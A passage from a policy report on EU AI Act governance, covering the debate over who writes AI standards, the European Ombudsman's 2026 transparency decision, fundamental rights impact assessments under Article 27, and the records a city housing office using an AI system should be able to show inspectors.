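The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, suggests that the Commission write common specifications for the safety and rights concerns that standards miss, and that a new benchmarking institute take up questions the standards committee avoids. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans for common specifications under the AI Act, though it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisation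 BEUC, proposes that the Commission's own scrutiny board check draft laws to make sure they do not delegate lawmaking to standards bodies.

### The Ombudsman's decision

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, make consultants declare their clients, and improve the balance of interests. In April 2026 Anjinho wrote to the Commission's president that transparency remained an open issue. In the letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she notes that the Court of Justice has not decided whether the public interest extends to minutes and lists of participants. The Commission had argued that it could not.

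The European Ombudsman decided the case on 25 November 2026 and announced the outcome two days later. She found no maladministration, according to her summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, that it meaningfully reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it is working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness, and made a series of suggestions. Her announcement is headlined *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

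Both sides can quote the Ombudsman's decision. Its finding of no maladministration only clears the Commission of misconduct. The Ombudsman did not rule on whether engineers should set criteria for discrimination, and her suggestions are not binding. The Commission also has a short record of reviewing AI standards. In a trial review in February 2025, about a dozen officials found problems with the drafts' level of detail, their scope and how they fit together. That suggests the officials read carefully, but they were reviewing drafts, and a year later the Commission had still cited no standard for the AI Act.

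### Article 27 and the case for simplification

Standards will not fix the weaknesses of the FRIA. Civil society organisations object that too few deployers have to carry one out, that those that do are not required to involve affected people, and that the public sees at most a summary. The European Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 would have required nearly every deployer of a high-risk system to carry out a FRIA and, except for small companies, to involve representatives of the people affected as far as possible. It would also have barred deployers from using a system if they could not produce a detailed plan for reducing the risks. The final Act requires a FRIA from fewer deployers and drops both the duty to involve representatives and the ban on use without a plan. The loss of the ban matters most, because without it a household will usually have to invoke the Charter or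 discrimination law after it has been harmed.

Advocates of simplification reply that organisations already write too much. The housing office describes the same software, data and safeguards in its data protection assessment, its FRIA, its database entry and ALTAI, and a small town may have one lawyer for all four. This repetition is a good reason to let deployers reuse text, as the 2026 amendment does, but not to narrow the FRIA's scope or check it less. If an authority read a random tenth of the FRIAs it received and published the common mistakes, every deployer would have a reason to be careful, without extra work for most of them.

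### The file the city should be able to show

The city should keep the assessment ready to hand over at any time, even if nobody ever asks for it. Some duties may not apply to its existing system until 2030. If a document listed below is missing for that reason, the city should explain this in the file.

| Document | What an outsider should be able to check |
| --- | --- |
| The supplier's declaration of conformity, instructions and list of standards | The error rate for each group, and whether each standard is a draft or the Official Journal cites it |
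| The FRIA and proof of notification | The counts behind each grade, and the tenants' association's objection about eviction |
| The database entry | Whether the summary matches the full FRIA |
| The oversight plan | Ten caseworkers, 2,000 hours a year, and a named manager who can suspend the recommendations |
| Test results | Hit rates for each group from the planted files, including rounds the city failed |
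| Quarterly totals and decisions | Whether errors among people born abroad reached ten, and what the manager did then |
| Refusal letters and disputes | Specific reasons, a direct telephone number, and how long households waited |

An inspector could begin with one refused household and ask for the original payslip, the recommendation, the notes of the phone call, the caseworker's reasons and the letter. She could then ask for the totals from the same quarter, because the office cannot show that it treats people born abroad equally without them.
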